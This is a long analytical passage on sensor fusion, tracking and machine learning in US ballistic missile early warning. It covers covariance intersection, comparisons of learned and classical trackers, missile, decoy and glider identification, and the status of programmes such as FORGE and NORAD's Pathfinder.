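Software also sets a gate, a maximum score beyond which it treats a detection as unrelated. The three-by-three block of pixels in the earlier satellite-image example was a simple gate. With a limit of 9 (three standard deviations), the gate around the satellite prediction in the Kalman example would extend about 34 km for radar detections. If the prediction were accurate only to 100 km, the gate would cover about 80 times the area. An unrelated object, such as a passing satellite, would then be much more likely to fall inside it and seem to confirm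 the launch.

A salvo makes matching much harder. There are more than 3.6 million ways to pair ten detections with ten tracks, even before allowing for missed missiles and false detections. Nearest-neighbour methods choose the best match immediately. Joint probabilistic data association uses all the plausible detections, weighted by their probability. Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps several possible pairings and discards those that later data contradict. This takes more computing and can delay a firm answer.

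Mistakes in matching detections affect the missile count. If the software fails to link two sets of detections from the same missile, it counts that missile twice and the attack looks larger than it is. If it links detections from two different missiles, the attack looks smaller. *On BMD Target Tracking* notes that a ballistic missile may separate into several pieces, so even perfect matching would not give the number of missiles directly. Identifying the pieces is a separate task.

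### Counting the same evidence twice

The Kalman update assumes that the errors in the prediction and the measurement are independent. This assumption fails if a radar's position estimate, with a standard error of 5 km, reaches a command centre directly and then again through a regional centre that has given it a new track number. If the software treats the two copies as estimates from different radars, it halves the variance from 25 to 12.5 km² and reports an error of 3.5 km, although the true error is still 5 km. If the estimate arrived by four routes, the reported error would be 2.5 km.

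The missile's estimated position doesn't change, so nothing on the screen looks wrong. But the software now underestimates the error in the track, which makes its gate too narrow. The software may then reject genuine detections or start a second track for the same missile.

American warning software discards duplicate messages, but only when it can recognise them as copies. A radar reading that another centre has blended into its own track is much harder to spot. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists several other causes of dependence between estimates, including shared starting assumptions, overlapping observations and use of the same motion model. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, says the assumption of independence routinely fails when several machines observe the same world and pool their estimates.

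Covariance intersection is a way to merge estimates when nobody knows how dependent they are. *Decentralized State Estimation* (2023) credits it to Julier and Uhlmann in 1997. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, it chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and computes:

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

new estimate = P × (w × x₁/P₁ + (1 − w) × x₂/P₂)

Ordinary fusion of independent estimates adds 1/P₁ and 1/P₂ in full. Covariance intersection multiplies them by weights w and 1 − w, which add up to one, so repeating an estimate doesn't reduce the variance. For the radar estimate that arrived twice, every choice of w gives a variance of 25 km² and the correct error of 5 km.

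However, the method also ignores independent evidence. If the satellite's estimate has an error of 10 km and the radar's has an error of 5 km, the method does best by setting w to give the radar all the weight, which leaves an error of 5 km instead of 4.5 km. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the method's results pessimistic because the method treats all the data as if they were completely correlated.

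Covariance intersection is more useful in two or three dimensions, where sensors have different strengths. Suppose one sensor is accurate to 2 km north–south and 10 km east–west, and another is the reverse. If their errors are independent, ordinary fusion gives about 2.0 km in both directions. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives about 2.8 km in both, still far better than the 10 km error each sensor has in its weaker direction.

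*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states that if neither input understates its error, the result of covariance intersection won't either, whatever the correlation between the inputs. The guarantee doesn't hold if a satellite is misaligned by 6 km but reports an error of 2 km, and covariance intersection won't correct the mistake. The guarantee also covers only where a missile is, not whether there is one, so it can't show how much a shared fault should reduce belief in an attack.

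In a warning network, engineers know a good deal about which tracks share data, so assuming the worst about the correlation between tracks seems wasteful. They could label each track with the readings that went into it and avoid counting those readings again. However, *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes fusion with only partial knowledge of the correlation as an active research area, while fusion with no such knowledge is mature.

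### Learned trackers against classical ones

Machine learning can take over matching detections to tracks, modeling how the target moves, or weighting each sensor. The tests below all use simulations or data from civilian vehicles, not missile warning data.

*Causal neural set filtering for online multi-target tracking* (Liu and Dai, 2026) compares how classical and learned trackers handle matching in three simulated scenes. In the easy scene, the sensor detected each target 95% of the time and added about five false detections per frame. In the hard scene, it detected each target 85% of the time and added about 15 false detections per frame, and its position measurements were noisier. Each tracker's score combines position error with penalties for missed and false targets, so lower is better.

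| Tracker | Type | Easy | Medium | Hard | Milliseconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple hypothesis tracking | Classical | 0.58 | 1.60 | 2.58 | 89 |
| GLMB | Classical | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.03 | 1,615 |
| PMBM | Classical | 0.27 | 0.98 | 1.95 | 81 |
| Track-MT3 | Neural network | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.68 | 117 |
| CNSF | Neural network with Kalman-style updates | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.65 | 31 |

GLMB and PMBM are modern statistical filters that also estimate how many targets exist. They perform much better than Track-MT3 in the easy scene but worse in the hard one. CNSF, Liu and Dai's own design, performs best in all three scenes. Much of its success depends on a hand-written rule that each detection should belong to only one track. Without this rule, its penalty for false targets in the hard scene rose from 0.25 to 1.33.

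The comparison favored each method in some ways. Liu and Dai gave the classical filters the true noise levels and detection rates, which no real operator would know exactly, but capped the number of hypotheses the filters could keep. The cap for multiple hypothesis tracking was only eight. The networks trained on simulations of the same three scenes used in the test, but a real attack might look quite different from anything in the training data.

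Another possibility is to use machine learning only to find the targets. In *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* (2025), a neural network picks targets out of sea clutter and a classical tracker tracks them. The combination beat existing methods in every scenario tested. But the paper leaves closely spaced targets to future work, and a missile salvo would produce such targets.

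The second use is modelling manoeuvres. The classical approach, the interacting multiple model filter, runs several Kalman filters at once, such as one for straight flight and one for turning. It weights each by how well it fits the latest measurements. *IMMNet* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the weighting and the Kalman gains with neural networks. On simulated aircraft flights, the average error fell from 1.32 metres to 0.29.

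That gap probably overstates the benefit of learning, because a better-tuned classical filter would presumably have done better. The noise varied between 1 and 7 metres, but even the classical filter given the most information was set to a fixed 4 metres. It was also set for the aircraft to change its type of motion about once every five steps, though each 400-second flight had only two scheduled changes. On the two flights that Zhao and colleagues examine individually, the classical filter had errors of 0.73 and 0.59 metres, while IMMNet had errors of 0.50 and 0.24 metres.

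Studies that compare neural networks with Kalman filters often don't optimize the filter as much as the network. *Optimization or Architecture* (2023) cites ten such studies. *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter* (2021) tested the effect of optimizing the filter. In one benchmark, three neural models beat a standard Kalman filter, but all three lost to an optimized one.

*Model-Free Neural Filtering* (Liu, Walker and Jain, 2026) provides the test closest to missile tracking. It simulated an object falling through the atmosphere while a sensor measured only its distance. The neural networks learned from examples without equations, while the classical filters had the correct equations and noise levels. The best network, Mamba-2, had an error of 0.631, practically the same as the 0.626 of the unscented Kalman filter, a classical filter for curved motion. The extended Kalman filter,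 a simpler variant, had an error of 5.289. The choice of classical filter therefore affected accuracy far more than the choice between the best classical filter and the best network.

In their other simulations, the result depended heavily on the task. When the sensor measured only direction, as a single infrared satellite does, the best network's error was about 7% below that of the best classical filter. For a small drone with known dynamics, the extended Kalman filter's error was about a twentieth of the best network's. The networks also needed a lot of data. With a twentieth as many training examples, Mamba-2's typical error rose by about two thirds.

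The classical filter is well suited to tracking a missile coasting above the atmosphere, because engineers can calculate its path from the laws of gravity without training data. The case for machine learning is stronger for weapons that manoeuvre and for missiles whose engines are still burning, since the thrust of a foreign missile is uncertain.

The third use is weighting sensors by condition. A classical filter often uses a fixed error figure for each sensor, but a sensor's real accuracy changes with distance, angle and the type of target. Mehrfard and colleagues, most of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, built a filter with separate learned modules for radar, laser scanner and camera. The filter adjusts its weights according to the kind of object, its motion and its position relative to the car. An earlier learned filter, KalmanNet, had done well in simulations, but on real car radar data it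 was less accurate and less stable than a rule-based filter.

On nuScenes, a set of recordings from real streets, the new learned filter's average error along the direction of travel was 2.13 metres, compared with 4.35 for an unscented Kalman tracker. The median error was 0.26 metres for both, so the learned filter was no better in a typical case, and its lower average came from fewer or smaller large errors. Avoiding large errors might be valuable in a warning system, but Mehrfard and colleagues did not tune the classical trackers intensively, and more tuning might have removed some of the same errors.

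They also checked whether each filter's reported uncertainty was realistic. A well-calibrated filter's position errors would fall within a certain range 90% of the time. On nuScenes, the learned filter's errors fell within that range 60% of the time and the unscented tracker's 37%. Neither result is good enough for fusion, which uses these uncertainties to weight the sensors and set the gates. Liu and colleagues did not test calibration, so a network that matches the Kalman filter's accuracy in their study may still be unable to replace it.

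### Fusing signals, tracks or judgements

Designers also have to choose how much processing each sensor's software does before the system combines the data. They can fuse raw signals, finished tracks or final judgements.

Fusing raw signals keeps the most information. *Movable Antenna-Enabled Multi-Static Cooperative Secure ISAC* (2026), which concerns networks of radio sensors, says this approach offers the highest potential resolution but needs very precise synchronization and high-capacity links. The benefit is greatest for faint targets. Suppose two infrared satellites each receive a signal from a plume that is 3.5 times the noise, and the detection threshold is set so that noise alone exceeds it once in 100,000 readings. Each satellite alone would detect the plume in 22% of frames, and at least one would detect it in about 40%. If the software adds the two signals before applying the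 threshold, it would detect the plume in about 75%.

However, the operator then has only one detection and can't use the second satellite to confirm it, because the software has already used that satellite's data. Infrared and radar signals are too different to add together like this, but a neural network could take both as inputs. If it did, comparing infrared with radar (dual phenomenology) would no longer provide a separate check on its output.

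In track fusion, each sensor's software first detects and follows objects by itself, as in the connected-car system in *Fusion or Confusion?* (2026). A central program then aligns the tracks, groups those that seem to belong to one object and merges each group. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026) describes merging by a weighted average, or by covariance intersection when the correlation between tracks is unknown. Fusing tracks requires much less data than combining the sensors' data before tracking, and the separate tracks can still be compared. But a signal too weak to start a track in its own sensor is lost.

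A merged track can also hide disagreement between sensors. Suppose two sensors, each with an error of 5 km, place a missile 20 km apart. That distance is just small enough to pass a gate of three standard deviations, so the software would put the missile halfway, 10 km from both estimates, and report an error of 3.5 km. It would report the same error if the sensors agreed perfectly, because the variance formula does not include the distance between the estimates.

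When judgements are fused, each sensor's chain reaches its own conclusion, such as "attack" or "no attack", and a rule combines these conclusions. This method needs the least data and keeps the chains most separate. The American requirement for two independent sensor systems works roughly this way. The weakness is that two matching conclusions may concern different objects. Satellites might report ten missiles while a radar reports two objects on unrelated paths, and a display of two positive results would not show the difference.

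A real system can use more than one of these designs. Saltini and colleagues describe processing hubs that match satellite detections with radar tracks to filter out false alarms, and they expect AI-driven fusion to speed up the confirmation of threats. But if the software uses the satellite track to select which radar detections to keep, the radar's confirmation is not fully independent of the satellite. Operators could check for this if they could see each sensor's original track next to the merged one, along with the detections the software rejected.

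## Identifying the missile, its target and its payload

A track shows where an object is and how it is moving. To assess an attack, officers also need to know what the object is, where it will land and what it carries. The American infrared satellite system already provides some of this information. Microwaves & RF's *SBIRS GEO Satellites Track Missiles Using Infrared Data* lists missile type, launch point, launch time, direction and predicted impact point among the contents of a launch report.

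| Question | Data that bear on it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite launch or missile? | Launch site, type of rocket, climb, published notices, final speed | An attack that copies a satellite launch |
| Which type of missile? | Brightness over time, burn time, acceleration | A new or modified missile |
| Launched from where? | First detections, known launch sites | Cloud that hides the first seconds of flight |
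| Aimed where? | Position, speed and direction when the engines stop, then radar | Any manoeuvre after that |
| One warhead or several? | Missile type, radar count of objects | Debris and decoys |
| Warhead or decoy? | Changes in radar echo and heat, slowing in the atmosphere | A well-made decoy |
| Nuclear or conventional? | No direct data | Missiles that can carry either |
| What does the attacker intend? | No direct data | Nearly everything |

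### Satellite launch or missile

The United States, China and Russia launched 303 space rockets in 2025, more than double their total for 2020 (Wright and Fetter, 2026, *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*). Early-warning satellites detect these launches as well as missile launches. Analysts recognise space launches by the launch site, the type of rocket and the way it climbs, and by a notice to air traffic published at least two days ahead.

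The clearest physical difference between a long-range missile launch and a satellite launch is final speed. A missile with a range of 10,000 km reaches about 6.9 km per second, while a satellite in low orbit needs about 7.8 km per second. But this difference appears only at the end of the burn, and a decision to alert the president may come before then.

In *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment*, Dichter tested whether a program could tell the two kinds of flight apart earlier. The data were the altitude and speed shown once a second in public webcasts of 122 civil launches. The program compares a new launch with all the stored ones, stretching or compressing time so that similar flights match even if one rocket burns faster. It then assigns the new launch to the class with the most weight among the three closest matches, giving rare classes extra weight. Dichter tested it on short stretches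 of flight, starting between 30 seconds and five minutes after liftoff.

| Observation time | Suborbital flights identified | Low-orbit launches identified | Higher-orbit launches identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 98.1% | 91.6% | 59.5% |
| 10 seconds | 99.0% | 92.2% | 65.1% |
| 20 seconds | 100% | 94.0% | 69.3% |
| 30 seconds | 100% | 94.6% | 72.5% |

In most of its mistakes, the program assigned a satellite to the wrong kind of orbit, which is harmless for warning. Mistaking a satellite launch for a suborbital one is more serious. After 30 seconds, the program did this for 0.3% of low-orbit launches, which would be about one a year at the 2025 rate. The launch site and the published notice would probably expose the error.

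The perfect score for suborbital flights is based on only nine of the 122 launches, none of which was a missile. One manufacturer accounted for eight launches, and the program recognised that company's rockets at the same rates as suborbital flights, so the two groups are probably mostly the same launches. The program may therefore have learned to recognise one company's rocket rather than suborbital flights in general.

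### Which missile

A long-range missile has to reach a much higher speed than a short-range one, so its engines usually burn for longer. A missile with a range of 300 km needs to reach only about 1.7 km a second. Brightness changes when one stage burns out and the next ignites, so the curve of brightness over time shows the number and timing of the stages. Acceleration is a clue to the missile's mass, because if two missiles have equally powerful engines, the heavier one gains speed more slowly.

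*Launch Detection Satellite System Engineering Error Analysis* (Beaulieu, Alfriend and Jerardi, 1998) describes how software identified missiles using data from the older Defense Support Program satellites. It compared the measured brightness with stored profiles of known missiles and picked the best match. The profile also gave the missile's normal height and distance from the launch site at each moment of the burn, with an adjustment for a steeper or flatter climb. The software then varied six numbers (launch time, latitude, longitude, altitude, heading and steepness) until the predicted directions to the plume best fitted the satellites' measurements.

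If the software picks the wrong missile type, it also fits the wrong trajectory. Beaulieu and colleagues say the missile profiles can be a major source of error, but their analysis assumes that the software chose the right type and that the missile followed its profile exactly. Their results therefore don't measure how often the software misidentifies a missile's type.

A learned classifier could weigh brightness, timing and acceleration together. Dichter cites work by Singh and colleagues, who used simulated flights to train a neural network to recognise five types of ballistic missile, each on a normal, high or low path. Dichter estimates that it takes thousands of flights to cover the full range of one rocket's performance. No country tests a missile that often, so most of the training data would have to come from simulation. For a foreign missile, the simulation would rest partly on guesses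 about its engines and weight.

### Where it will land

Once the engines stop, a ballistic missile's path depends almost entirely on its position, speed and direction at that moment, which engineers call burnout. Small errors in the burnout speed become large errors on the ground. Wright and Fetter give burnout speeds of 6.3 km a second for a range of 7,500 km and 6.9 for 10,000 km, on the most energy-efficient paths. From these figures:

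2,500 km ÷ 600 metres a second ≈ 4 km of range for each metre a second

An error of 20 metres a second, or about 0.3%, in the missile's estimated speed would move the predicted impact point by about 80 km. Over a 30-minute flight, the extra speed accounts for only 36 km of this. The rest arises because a faster missile climbs higher and stays up longer. Small errors in direction have less effect. At a range of 10,000 km, a heading error of a tenth of a degree shifts the impact point sideways by about 11 km.

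With an error of 80 km, officers could tell which part of the country was under attack, but often not whether the target was a missile base or a nearby city.

The time of burnout is hard to measure precisely. Each Defense Support Program satellite scanned the Earth once every ten seconds, so the engines could stop at any point between the last detection and the next scan. The software usually assumed the midpoint, which could be wrong by up to five seconds. If a missile is accelerating at 30 metres per second squared near the end of its burn, a five-second error changes its estimated speed by 150 metres per second and its estimated range by about 600 km. Several satellites scanning at different moments would shorten the time between scans and reduce the error.

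Beaulieu and colleagues simulated missiles with a range of 300 km to find out which improvements would most help estimate the impact point. Errors in the measured direction to the plume mattered more than errors in the satellites' positions, and clock errors hardly mattered. The area of uncertainty around the impact point shrank roughly in proportion to the time between scans, so scanning every 2.5 seconds left about a quarter of the original area. A better view of the last seconds of the burn therefore helps a lot, and software cannot fully make up for measurements the sensor never took.

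In Wright and Fetter's timeline of an intercontinental missile attack, radar measurements update the target prediction about ten minutes after launch. As with tracking, machine learning could improve the earlier prediction from satellite data more than the updated one.

### How many warheads, and which are real

A missile with several warheads usually carries them on a small manoeuvring stage called a bus. After the main engines stop (burnout), the bus changes speed or direction slightly before releasing each warhead. At the sensitivity given above, a change of 100 metres a second moves the impact point by about 400 km. A prediction based on the missile's path at burnout can therefore be wrong about where most of its warheads will land, even if that path was measured accurately.

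Analysts can estimate the most warheads a missile is likely to carry from its type, though it may carry fewer. Radars can count the objects after release, but the count may include the bus, the spent rocket stage, fragments and decoys. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon and a heavy warhead released at the same velocity follow the same path, so tracking alone cannot distinguish them. Air resistance slows the balloon more than the warhead, but only in roughly the last minute of flight.

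Before that, software has to rely on how each object's appearance changes over time. An object's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar, changes as it turns. A warhead that spins steadily gives a regular pattern, whereas debris tends to tumble. *Using a Kernel Adatron for Object Classification with RCS Data* (2010), which the US Army's space and missile command supported, describes an attempt to identify objects' shapes from these changes. The paper describes neural networks as fast enough but too inaccurate for most applications, and instead uses a learning method that finds the best boundary between classes.

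Heat also gives clues to what an object is. Resch, in *Exo-atmospheric Discrimination of Thrust Termination Debris and Missile Segments*, trained a neural network on how an object's infrared brightness changed over several seconds. The network picked out the warhead in 97% of 90 simulated scenarios, which corresponds to three misses. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, even if real objects behaved exactly like the simulated ones.

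Networks have improved greatly since then, but public results on real warheads and decoys are still scarce. *Improving classification of ballistic, non-cooperative radar targets* (Tennebø, 2022) compared learned classifiers with the defence company Saab's own algorithms for radars that locate enemy weapons by tracking their projectiles. Tennebø observes that the defence industry has not widely adopted machine learning for such work, at least not publicly. The Pentagon evidently still wants better tools. According to a request to industry quoted in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), current tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects."

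Missile defence needs to distinguish warheads from decoys more than early warning does, because an interceptor fired at a decoy cannot stop a warhead. For early warning, one missile carrying a warhead and ten decoys is still an attack by one missile. Mistaking decoys for warheads matters mainly if it makes a limited attack look like a large one, and officers can guard against that by comparing the radar count with the number of launches the satellites detected.

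### Hypersonic gliders

A hypersonic glider rides a rocket to high speed, then separates and glides through the upper atmosphere, turning as it goes. Dunham (2020) argues that American missile warning still relies on the assumption that most missiles follow predictable arcs, although most of potential adversaries' missiles can manoeuvre to some degree.

A glider's booster produces a plume about as visible as any other missile's, so Law, Gliponeo and colleagues overstate the difficulty of detecting the launch when they state that gliders can evade the existing space and ground sensors. Tracking is harder after burnout, because the glider is much dimmer than the plume. Air friction keeps it hot, and Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, report that some experts think today's infrared satellites could follow it. The more common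 view is that full tracking needs additional satellites. The glider's brightness also depends on how it flies. Autenrieb and Gruhn (2025), in *Control Allocation Algorithm for Hypersonic Glide Vehicles with Input Limitations*, simulated a steering method that favours low drag, which lowers the surface temperature and makes the glider harder to detect in infrared.

Ground radars detect gliders late because gliders fly low. An object at height *h* comes over a radar's horizon at a distance of √(2*Rh* + *h*²), where *R* is the Earth's radius of 6,371 km. The warhead of a missile with a 7,500 km range climbs to about 1,370 km and can be in view from 4,400 km away. A glider at a height of 50 km comes into view only when it is about 800 km away. At 5 km a second, it covers that distance in less than three minutes.

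Gliders also make it much harder to predict the target. Wright and Fetter calculate that a glider starting at 6.5 km a second, with twice as much lift as drag, could travel more than 6,000 km forward and up to about 1,400 km to either side. Even if defenders knew its exact speed and direction at the start of the glide, the possible targets would still cover most of a continent.

Machine learning can at least identify what kind of vehicle is flying. *A Machine Learning Approach to Classify Hypersonic Vehicle Trajectories* (2021) reports that its programs could use segments of flight paths to tell several gliders and an ordinary re-entry vehicle apart with high accuracy. Accuracy rose with time after liftoff, so the identification is least reliable early in the flight, when a warning would be most useful.

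Predicting the path is harder, and some published successes come from very easy tests. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (Baradaran, 2025) reports high accuracy from a network that combines three kinds of layer. The training data came from a simulated 300-second flight that began at an altitude of 80 km and a speed of 5.1 km/s. The simulation fixes the missile's heading at zero, so the missile never turns left or right. The result therefore does not show how well the network would predict the path of a manoeuvring glider.

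Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Attack Intent Inference of Hypersonic Glide Vehicle*, set a more realistic problem, in which a simulated glider could turn toward any of six targets. Their method uses probability calculations instead of a neural network:

1. It gives each of the six targets an equal probability at the start.
2. It estimates the glider's current state and simulates 2,000 possible continuations with randomly chosen turns.
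3. It keeps the continuations that reach a target and uses them to predict the glider's next movement for each target.
4. It compares the predictions with what the glider actually does and updates the probabilities. Targets that the defender considers more valuable get extra influence, which the method can reduce if the glider does not behave as expected.

Nam and colleagues ran each case 300 times. They counted a run as a success if the method gave the true target a probability above 90% before the glider dropped to about 35 km, below which an interceptor would be of little use. A method based only on physics took about 230 seconds to identify the target. The new method was faster and succeeded more often, even when the glider's target was chosen at random, although in that case its probabilities stayed spread across possible targets for longer.

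The test was still easier than a real attack would be. The software received the glider's position to within about 60 metres and knew all six possible targets in advance, whereas a real country has hundreds of plausible targets. The value given to each target is also a guess about the attacker's priorities. If a government ranks its capital highest, the software will tend to predict an attack on the capital while the evidence is ambiguous, the prediction most likely to rush a leader into a decision.

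For some weapons, the information needed to identify the target does not exist until very late in flight. A fractional orbital bombardment system puts a warhead into orbit and fires a rocket to bring it down before it completes a full orbit. Wright and Fetter find that a defender could not accurately predict the target until that rocket stopped burning, which could be two minutes before impact. Before then, software could only guess where the warhead was likely to go.

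### The payload and the attacker's intent

Hruby and Miller suggest that a well-trained AI system could tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one better and faster than people can. They call the ability to distinguish a nuclear attack from a conventional one perhaps the most stabilizing benefit of AI with advanced sensors, but they do not describe a measurement that could separate the two.

Infrared sensors measure heat, and radars measure position, motion and reflected signal. A nuclear warhead and a conventional one can have the same outer shell, weight and path, so these measurements may not distinguish them. Nuclear material gives off radiation, but too little for a sensor hundreds of kilometres away to detect. Wright and Fetter say nobody has developed a technical way to tell whether even a satellite, which can be inspected repeatedly in orbit, carries a nuclear warhead, though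 there are proposals.

The closest thing to a clue about a payload's contents is its weight. By Wright and Fetter's figures, a missile like the American Minuteman III can accelerate 900 kg to 6.90 km a second or 510 kg to 7.84 km a second, so each kilogram removed adds roughly 2.4 metres a second. A payload 50 kg lighter would change the final speed by about 120 metres a second, which sensors might well detect if analysts knew the missile thoroughly. But the attacker could mask this difference by adding ballast or stopping the engines early, and even an accurate weight would not show what the payload contains.

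Dual-capable missiles, such as China's DF-26, pose a serious problem because they can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Correctly identifying a missile as a DF-26 would leave open the most important question, which is whether its warhead is nuclear. If both kinds of warhead would produce the same data, the data cannot change the odds. For example, if analysts believed before a launch that a missile had a 20% chance of carrying a nuclear warhead, the chance would still be 20% after a perfect analysis of its plume and path.

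The attacker's intent is even harder to infer from sensor data. Engineers use the word "intent" more narrowly. Nam and colleagues use it to mean which of six places a glider will hit. In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026), it means whether an aircraft is attacking at that moment, judged from 13 features of generated flight paths, such as speed, altitude and angle of approach. Neither assessment would show whether a missile was a limited strike meant as a warning, an unauthorized launch or the start of a large war, since all three could follow the same path.

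In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) argues that judging whether a launch is a real threat requires political and military context that AI may lack. One response is to give the software that context. Peck describes a Pentagon request for a system that would combine radar and satellite data with classified intelligence reports and issue alerts with confidence scores, ideally within two seconds and at most five.

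Current AI models can read and compare reports far faster than officers can. They could plausibly check within seconds whether a country had announced a test, whether an exercise was under way, or whether the unit that fired the missile was known to have nuclear warheads. These checks could correct a mistaken first impression, and they may be the most useful thing AI can do for this part of the assessment. But the models could only use information that people or other sensors had already collected, and they could not determine from the launch itself which warhead the crew had loaded.

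AI could improve an estimate of what a missile is likely to carry, but it could not confirm the payload. An alert that reads "nuclear, 90%" might rest entirely on an old intelligence report about the launch base, yet appear on the screen beside a speed and position that sensors had just measured. Officers would need to see which parts of the assessment came from the sensors and which came from earlier beliefs about the adversary.

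## Networks and software that carry the data

Before a computer can fuse a satellite's track with a radar's, it has to receive both in a form it can read. Much of the current American effort goes into making that possible, mostly through ordinary software engineering. Distance adds little delay, since a radio signal from a satellite 22,000 miles up arrives in about an eighth of a second. The longer delays come from processing and from people having to coordinate between systems that can't exchange data.

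The main American projects stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Project | What it does | Status | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE data processing | Turns satellite data into missile reports | In service with one squadron | Yes, according to its supplier |
| FORGE command and control | Operates the satellites | In development, expected to work fully in 2028 | None announced |
| Low-orbit tracking satellites | Form tracks on board and send them down | First operational demonstration planned for January 2027 | Unclear |
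| Radar digitisation | Converts radar signals to digital form earlier | Planned, progress unclear | Not in itself |
| Pathfinder | Merges data from many sensors for NORAD | In use by 2021 | Yes, but its exact role is unclear |
| Project Hydra | Links Space Force ground systems | Prototype contracts | In at least one of three prototypes |
| Golden Dome command software | Matches missile tracks with interceptors | In development | Unclear |
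| NORAD dashboards | Merge sensor data, intelligence and plans | Budget request for 2027 | Yes |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Merges sensor data with intelligence reports | Requested, no known award | Required |

### FORGE and its satellites

FORGE, the new ground system for the infrared satellites, consists of data processing software, software to command the satellites, and relay stations that receive their signals. The Space Force broke the troubled project into smaller pieces in 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025). When the article was published, officials predicted that the command software would work fully in 2028, and Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Peraton had just won a contract worth up to $244.2 million for the relay stations.

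Data processing is furthest along. The 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted new hardware in April 2024 and the accompanying software in September 2025. Space Operations Command promised more accuracy "at a faster cadence" but gave no figures and did not mention machine learning. The software comes in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run, so engineers can replace one program without rebuilding the rest. This should make it easier to add a learned classifier later, or to remove one that works badly.

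A ground system can pass its acceptance tests and still fail when connected to other systems. The Space Force accepted a new control system for its GPS satellites in July 2025 but cancelled it in April 2026, after testing with the wider GPS network revealed extensive problems, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). FORGE is in a better position because a squadron already uses part of it, but many of the satellites it is supposed to serve are not yet in orbit, so nobody has tested it with their live data.

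In September 2026 the Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites, as Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reported. Their successors, the SBIRS satellites, will have to carry the mission until newer ones arrive, and those are late. GAO gave these dates in July 2026:

| Satellites | Planned dates | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Two in high orbit over the equator (Next-Gen OPIR) | First launch in the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest | 7 months later than GAO reported in 2025 |
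| Two in polar orbits (Next-Gen OPIR) | Launches in September 2028 and September 2030 | On schedule |
| First 12 in medium orbit | Launches in May 2027 and February 2028 | First launch 8 months later |
| First operational group in low orbit | Launches from May 2026 at the earliest | 13 months later than first planned |

The Space Force has spent more than $3 billion on the polar satellites, but its fiscal 2027 budget request would cancel them in favour of satellites in lower orbits, according to Defense Daily's *Space Force Again Moves To Terminate Next-Generation Missile Warning Polar Satellite Program*.

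GAO attributes the later launch of the first high-orbit satellite to a crowded launch schedule, but the satellite's software was also behind schedule. Tests of the payload's flight software revealed so many anomalies that the subcontractor put its staff on round-the-clock shifts. The subcontractor also reported a cost overrun of about $340 million, which it blamed on complex software and engineering problems.

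GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) explains that each low-orbit satellite can observe a given area for only about ten minutes. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, so several satellites would have to follow it in turn. At each handover, software has to match the new satellite's track to the previous one, or it will count the missile twice. The satellites' speed also makes it harder to separate a target from the moving background.

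These satellites will do much of the processing on board. A computer finds possible missiles in the images and forms two-dimensional tracks, which record each object's brightness, motion and position in the image. It sends the tracks to the ground in a standard format, directly or by laser through other satellites. Sending tracks takes much less transmission capacity than sending images. But if ground stations receive only tracks, they can't recover a faint missile that the onboard program rejected, and weak signals from two satellites can't be combined to detect a missile that neither would have detected alone.

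Laser communication between satellites is a weak point. In its July report, GAO repeated an earlier finding that the Space Development Agency, which is buying the low-orbit satellites, had yet to demonstrate a laser link in space between terminals from two different developers. The first medium-orbit satellites aren't required to communicate with the low-orbit ones, so software on the ground will have to merge their data. This makes the ground system more important, even though much of the money is going into space.

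### Radars, NORAD and missile defence

The Space Force also plans to digitise its strategic warning radars, which consist of thousands of small antennas. In an older design, analogue electronics combine the antennas' signals before a converter turns the result into numbers. Converting the signals earlier preserves more detail and lets engineers rewrite software to change how the radar searches or filters out interference. This is ordinary engineering, but it would also produce richer data for training a model.

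NORAD's Pathfinder is the best-known American attempt to merge data from different owners. Before it, data stayed in separate systems and NORAD could not view it all together. Mishra and Reiner report that merging the data has let operators assess threats faster, and they list Pathfinder as an example of machine learning. Their account rests on a press report from March 2021, so their figure of more than 300 sensors is over five years old. They do not explain which parts of Pathfinder use machine learning or whether ballistic missile warning depends on it. Some of the gain in speed may come from putting all the data on one screen rather than from machine learning.

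The Air Force asked for $39.2 million in fiscal 2027 to modernise data centres and experiment with AI at NORAD and Northern Command, which is responsible for defending the US homeland, according to Forecast International's *NORAD's Two Paths Amid Modernization*. The planned software would summarise intelligence, draft operation plans and give analysts "AI driven dashboards" that combine sensor data with logistics and mission plans. The Air Force's examples are border monitoring and illicit trafficking, not nuclear attack. Still, analysts could come to use the same dashboards for several missions, including some for which they were never tested.

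Project Hydra would connect the Space Force's ground systems. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces, runs it with Space Systems Command. DefenseScoop's *DIU, Space Force tap 3 companies for tactical C2 prototyping effort* (2026) reported on December 4 that the two organizations had chosen Anduril, DRS Raft and Snowflake to build prototypes. Snowflake says it will connect data where they are already stored and use AI-driven analysis to produce a common picture. Anduril will supply a network that keeps working if one of its nodes fails.

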